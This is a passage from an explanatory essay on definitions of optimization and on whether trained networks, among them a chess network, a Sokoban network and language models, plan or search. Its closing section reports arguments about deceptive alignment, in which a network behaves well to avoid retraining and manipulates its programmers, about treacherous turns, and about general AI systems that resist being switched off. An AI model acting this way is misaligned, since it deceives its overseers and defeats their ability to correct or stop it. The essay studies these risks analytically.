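We could rank all the states instead and ask whether the system keeps moving up the ranking. Flint worried that this would make everything an optimizing system, since we can always invent a ranking that fits what a system did. The commenter replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If we move the rock out of the box, nothing else happens. The only ranking that would fit is one that puts all states level, and we can rule that out just as we rule out a target set that contains every state. Flint accepted this and became more open to rankings,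 but he wanted a measure of how tightly a ranking constrains the system. Otherwise we could rank states by entropy, and every physical system would count as an optimizing system.

### Black holes, pandemics and learning

Flint agreed that putting a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy makes the galaxy a system that optimizes for a bigger black hole. A commenter credited this example to the AI researcher Ramana Kumar. Flint compared it to a ball rolling down a hill, and added that his definition was therefore not yet a good definition of agency. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* also accepts that simple systems of this kind optimize, but calls them boring and treats agents as the more interesting class.

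Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued in a review of *The ground of optimization* that this breadth makes the definition much less useful. She also pointed out that the definition isn't especially new, because it resembles the idea of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time under fixed rules. An attractor is a set of states that a system tends towards from a wide variety of starting points. Flint had acknowledged the connection. Kosoy added that his condition about perturbations is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a push must still be heading for the target.

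Her main objection was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Balls and bacteria can't do this. If we ignore learning, "optimization risks" include AI, pandemics (bacteria optimize for infection) and runaway global warming (which optimizes for higher temperatures), even though these dangers need very different solutions.

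Flint claimed that optimizing systems are a broader class than goal-directed agents but a narrower class than AI systems. Kosoy asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, and noted that Flint's example, the tree, isn't an AI. The √2 program would fit, though almost no one who worries about AI has such a program in mind. Her objection is strong if the definition is used to identify dangerous systems, but weaker if it is used as a broad category that includes agents, which is all Flint claimed when he accepted the black hole as an example.

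### Testing the definition in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar make the definition more exact by applying it to a world with very simple physics. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rules don't distinguish an agent from its environment.

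They matched some of Flint's examples to well-known patterns. A block of four live cells, like the bottle cap, stays as it is until something hits it. A glider, like the satellite, travels across the grid and doesn't return to its path after a collision. An eater, like the ball in the valley, recovers its own shape after destroying a glider that runs into it.

Their definition of robustness starts with a pattern p, a set C of possible surroundings and a target set P of board states. The pattern is robust for P within C if the board eventually enters P whenever p is placed in any of the surroundings in C. For example, an eater is robust for the target "nothing on the board but the eater" when the surroundings contain only gliders heading towards it. The surroundings also account for later perturbations, since a glider that starts far away takes time to arrive. The basin of attraction is defined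 as the largest set of surroundings for which the pattern is robust, so nobody can choose it by hand, as was done in the one-way bottle cap example.

A pattern is retargetable if small changes to it produce patterns that are robust for different targets. A glider gun, which keeps emitting gliders, can fire into any quarter of the board if we rotate it. Some patterns work as general-purpose computers, and changing their input changes what they calculate. Krakovna and Kumar suspected that retargetability conflicts with robustness, because if a small change to the input gives the computer a new target, anything in the surroundings that alters the input does so too.

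All of this depends on what counts as "small" and "large", and they found no clearly correct way to measure size. They could count the boards in a set, count the live cells, or use the length of the shortest description. The problem affected one of their own examples. They had originally listed the empty board as an optimizing system, since a stray live cell soon dies and leaves the board empty again. Then they noticed that any finite pattern also survives the addition of a stray cell far enough away. By that standard every finite pattern would be an optimizing system, so they withdrew the example.

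### Altair's orderings

Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) keeps the physical system changing over time but replaces the target set with a ranking of states. Optimization happens when the system moves up the ranking. A state's score equals Yudkowsky's optimization power, and the amount of optimization between two states is the difference between their scores.

Suppose we toss three coins and want heads. The chance of at least one head is 7/8, which corresponds to about 0.19 bits, and the chance of three is 1/8, or 3 bits. Going from one head to three is therefore about 2.81 bits of optimization. The measure also works for the traveller who wants to go as fast as possible, because outcomes can be ranked even if there is no best one.

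The drawback is that we need a baseline again. In Altair's example, probes land on a cloudy planet and roll together into clusters. This counts as fewer bits of optimization if we already know that the surface is covered with craters. The definition also no longer includes recovery from a push. If a gust of wind happens to turn over two coins and leave three heads, that counts as 2.81 bits of optimization, even though the next gust may undo it.

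A reader thought a solar flare would qualify as optimization. Altair agreed that it probably would, and said he was deliberately separating optimization from agency to understand the simpler idea first. He also acknowledged Flint's worry that someone could choose the ranking after seeing what the system did, but he considered this problem solved and discussed it in another draft.

Altair has since developed this approach at Dovetail, whose wiki he writes. He describes its statements about optimization as the group's opinion, in *About this wiki*, because researchers in the field would agree on very few of them without changes. The page *Order-theoretic optimization* reduces the idea to two orderings, one of states and one of moments in time. These are enough to tell whether a system is going up the ranking. To tell which of two systems is optimizing more strongly, we usually need probabilities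 or utilities as well. (Dovetail uses "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, which is different from Yudkowsky's measure.)

A ranking of states also gives us no way to score a whole run. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that without numbers we can't take an average, so we have to pick one state to represent the run, such as the worst or the median. If we pick the worst, the best agent is the one that lets things deteriorate least. Altair's bits are one solution, but they reintroduce the probabilities.

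Dovetail's approach does let us look for an optimizer inside an optimizing system. According to *Optimizer*, another page of the wiki, we can compare two states that differ only in one region. If one leads to optimization and the other doesn't, this is good evidence that the region is responsible. But by this test, Filan's liver again seems to be responsible for the bank balance.

Formal work continues without agreement on these points. In 2026, someone asked on the forum LessWrong whether there was an accepted threshold at which a system becomes an optimizer. The reply, in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, called this "kind of an open research question". It added that, roughly, a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches a target from different starting conditions and despite different obstacles.

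## Whether trained networks are optimizers, and what that changes in arguments about risk

Whether a neural network is an optimizer depends on the definition of "optimizer" and on whether we mean the training run that produced the network, the finished network as a fixed function from inputs to outputs, or the network acting in some environment.

| | Search definition | Control | Optimizing system |
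| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | Yes | Not usually | Yes |
| Network as a fixed function | Only if it searches internally | No | Usually not |
| Network acting in an environment | Only if it searches internally | Yes, if its actions steer towards something | Only if the whole system recovers from disturbances |

Demski counts a training run as selection. It also resembles Flint's √2 program in that later steps will usually repair the damage if someone alters some of the weights halfway through. The run may then end at different weights that work about as well.

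*The ground of optimization* classifies a feed-forward network that identifies faces in images as an AI system but not an optimizing system. The network's weights stop changing when training ends, and because it is feed-forward, each calculation passes through its layers only once. If we corrupt a number in a middle layer, the later layers calculate from the corrupted number, and nothing corrects the answer. But a feed-forward network could meet the search definition if its layers compared several candidate answers and chose the best. So a network could be a mesa-optimizer without being an optimizing system.

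A network can also become part of an optimizing system without doing any more searching. Suppose a network that locates faces drives a motor that keeps a camera pointed at whoever is speaking. If someone knocks the camera aside, the motor swings it back. The camera, network and motor together are now a controller and an optimizing system, although the network runs the same computation as before.

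### Looking for search in a chess network

To apply the search definition, researchers have to look inside the network. Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The full engine searches, because it runs a search program that people wrote. It is harder to tell whether the neural network that guides this program also searches. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move in a single pass, and it plays well even with the search program switched off.

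In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that the network looks ahead. They used puzzles that it solves correctly and that have one clearly best line of play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) summarize the evidence in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Jenner and colleagues altered a board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered board into its calculation for the original. This disrupted the right answer unusually strongly if the player's second move would land on that square. They also found a connection that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move, and cutting it made the right move much less likely. Finally, they trained a simple program to predict the player's second move from the network's internal activity alone.

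Representing one line of future moves doesn't meet the search definition, which requires comparing options. Someone who has memorized a combination from a book knows the move after next without having considered any others. To show that the network searches, researchers would have to find several candidate lines inside it and something that scores them, then show that changing a score changes the move.

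Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the look-ahead determines what the network plays. They took its internal state after each of its 15 layers and fed it directly to the output to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, including only those where the network would find the rest of the solution if someone played the earlier moves for it.

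The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The tests from 2024 gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The following move could be predicted with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

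To test whether this preference was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference for safety matters, but the adjustment does more than recover solutions the network had already found. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, and the adjustment caused 519 new successes and 129 new failures.

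Leela's network is trained to match the results of the engine's search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so the training objective did not cause these mistakes. The positions had probably never come up in training, and the network applied a habit that is sensible in ordinary games but loses in these positions.

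The network's second output estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was better for the position after the right move than after the move the network chose. So the network doesn't reliably choose the move that its own evaluation rates higher. These scores weren't available when the network chose, because the evaluation needs a separate pass for each new position. Anyone who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it decided the move would have made the wrong prediction in all 8,648 positions. It is just as risky to infer from a wrong move that the network failed to find the right one.

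### Planning in Sokoban and in text

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban comes closer to meeting the search definition. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner. The network stores its plans as grids of activity, in which a high value on a square means a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

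So the network represents alternatives and chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs from the training reward. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for each step, but the path values don't depend on length. The network tends to choose shorter paths only because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Whether it fully meets the search definition depends on whether these values count as an explicitly represented objective. They work partly like scores, but much of the preference comes from how the paths grow, and no separate part of the network scores a finished plan.

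Language models sometimes plan too. Earlier researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet, and found the words "rabbit" and "habit" both active inside it before it began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "habit". Having two candidate words active at once is closer to comparing options than Leela's single line of moves is, but the experiment doesn't show what scored the two words, or whether anything did.

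*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general test. Under the test, a model is planning for a later word if it already represents that word, and if suppressing the representation removes the word from the output and changes both the next word and some of the words in between. The researchers applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It wrote its couplet without planning, and "habit" became relevant only when the model was about to write it. In programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one word to the next. In one case, when it was about to write a comma, it already represented a "1" that it would need eight tokens (words or parts of words) later. When the researchers suppressed the "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the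 program failed its test. The version of Gemma without instruction training also planned, but less effectively.

### Are language models "dynamical systems, but not optimizers"?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the question from behaviour. They ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. To find out, they usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

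error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 10 and a model always says 12, its squared error is 4, all from bias. If it says 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its average squared error is also 4, but all from variance. Error-incoherence is their term for the share of the error that comes from variance.

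They tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy, so the rise wasn't only because harder questions need more thought. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance.

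In another experiment, they trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to imitate an optimization algorithm that moves downhill in fixed-length steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, then had to continue from its own predictions. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their reliability in getting there.

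Hägele and colleagues compare this to training a mesa-optimizer. But a network can calculate a downhill step from a formula without comparing alternatives, as Demski supposed missiles do. Flint's definition fits the experiment better, because we can start the network from many positions, or move it partway through, and see whether it still heads for the bottom.

The paper also states that language models before reinforcement learning are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Under Flint's definition a system can be both, since an optimizing system is a dynamical system with an attractor. The paper argues that systems which optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small fraction of all dynamical systems, so we shouldn't expect a model to be one unless considerable effort goes into making it one. The fraction may be that small for systems that follow one exact objective, but it isn't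 for Flint's broader class, because a system can change slightly and still belong to it. For example, a ball will still roll to the bottom of a valley if we slightly change the valley's shape. Training also doesn't pick a dynamical system at random, so the fraction alone doesn't tell us how likely a trained model is to be an optimizer.

One LessWrong commenter gave a better reason to think that such models are weak optimizers. A different prompt can completely change the direction of a model that has only learned to predict text, whereas the Go program AlphaGo plays to win from any position. But the type of training doesn't settle whether a model is an optimizer. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* warns that the terminology of reinforcement learning makes people too ready to believe that it creates agents. It adds that a model could seek power without reinforcement learning.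 Gemma could plan before instruction training, which also suggests that at least some of the relevant machinery can develop that early.

Error-incoherence doesn't test Flint's definition either. In the programming tasks, each unit test counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose one model passes a test 99 times in 100 and another passes it once in 100. The variance is 0.0099 for both, but that is 99% of the first model's error and 1% of the second's. The model that almost always reaches the target therefore has much higher error-incoherence. As the paper says, the measure is relative and can rise while the total error falls, which makes it a poor guide to whether something is an optimizer.

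It also compares separate attempts, while Flint asks what happens when we disturb a single attempt. We could delete one of a programming agent's files or undo an edit halfway through and see whether the agent still finishes the job. An agent might recover from every such change and still write a different program each time, just as Flint's tree grows into a different shape after losing a branch.

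### What each argument about risk needs

On AXRP, Hubinger divided the problem of giving an AI system the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained network's own objective to match the training objective. The 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues is mainly about inner alignment. It applies only if the network searches for ways to meet an objective of its own, and if that objective can differ from the training objective while still producing good results during training. The network might then competently pursue the wrong objective in a new situation.

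*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the same 2019 work, argues that training could produce such a network because search is useful when tasks are very diverse. Training can only provide rules of thumb that were useful in the past, and it can correct them only after the network has acted. A network that searches can look for a good action as soon as it encounters a new case.

The argument about deception also requires that the network's objective extend beyond the current task and that the network understand that training could change that objective. It might then behave well to avoid being changed. According to *Deceptive Alignment*, also from 2019, such a network could treat its programmers as part of the threat and try to manipulate or plan around them. This would take much more planning than anyone has shown in Leela or the Sokoban network. The Sokoban network does show that a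 learned objective can differ from the training reward, though in its case the difference is harmless. Given the forgotten puzzles, researchers who found a dangerous plan inside a network couldn't assume that the network would act on it, or that a network that didn't act on it would still not do so after a small change.

Demski thought that a system could be badly misaligned without any search. In *Selection vs Control*, he suggested that a controller might powerfully optimize for the wrong thing, but wouldn't do so through an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Suppose a lunar lander trains only on red landing pads and learns to steer towards red ground. At a new site, it might land skilfully on a patch of red rock without comparing any plans.

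Demski developed the idea in *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* (2020) and *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. He used "mesa-controller" for a trained system that steers effectively towards an objective by any method, including memorized strategies. He argued that a mesa-controller is as concerning as a system that searches if the two are equally effective. He also doubted that anyone could say exactly which methods count as search. Solving for the best answer with calculus, for example, falls between trying every option, which is clearly search, and looking up an answer in a table, which clearly isn't. He came to think that even deception might not need search, because a system could combine separate knowledge of its goal and of the world without going through a list of options.

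Richard Ngo objected that this definition covers any highly competent system, so the term "competent policy" would do just as well. Demski replied that he wanted to exclude systems that are "totally myopic", such as one that answers each question without regard for what happens afterwards, but he wasn't sure how to define this. He also acknowledged a good argument for a narrower definition. A system might pick up one bad habit by accident, but there is little reason to expect many bad habits that all serve the same wrong goal unless the system represents that goal. This seems to be the strongest reason to keep looking for objectives inside networks, even if we don't require search.

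Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made an argument about risk that doesn't depend on AI systems having internal objectives. In a comment on Flint's post, he proposed that an AI system solves a task if adding it to an environment creates an optimizing system that moves towards the task's target set. An AI system is more general the more varied the tasks it can solve and the better it solves them. As AI systems become more general, people will use them for more valuable work. The systems will also become robust to more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to switch them off. The result could be a powerful optimizing system whose target isn't the one we wanted.

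This argument doesn't require the AI system to search or to represent a goal. The emphasis on generality also helps answer Kosoy's complaint that Flint's definition treats AI and pandemics alike, since a bacterium can't solve many different tasks. But Shah noticed that an accounting program would count as an optimizing AI, because together with an accountant it forms a system that tends towards correct accounts. He suggested requiring the system to keep working despite changes in what the human does. The step about switching off is the most uncertain, because robustness to one disturbance doesn't guarantee robustness to another. A robot that can cope with moved furniture may still stop when someone presses its off switch.

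Shah also pointed out that Flint's framework can't express "trying", because it leaves out a system's internals and describes only where the system tends to go. This matters because some researchers want an AI system that is at least trying to do what its user wants, even if it makes mistakes. Flint suggested calling an AI system aligned if adding it to a person's surroundings doesn't change the target the person was already moving towards, and only changes how quickly or reliably they get there. He agreed that this definition doesn't capture intentions.

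Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with known answers, where they thought the training objective was reasonably well specified. They worry that if the objective is badly specified, more capable models will consistently pursue what it rewards instead of what people intended, and that this will eventually cause most of their errors. They therefore think their results make research on badly specified objectives more important.

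Their forecast also depends on how well AI systems correct themselves. They note that variance usually builds up over a long task unless something corrects it, and that actions in the real world often can't be undone. An agent that noticed and fixed its mistakes would have fewer accidents. It would also be closer to an optimizing system in Flint's sense, and more reliable at reaching a wrong target.
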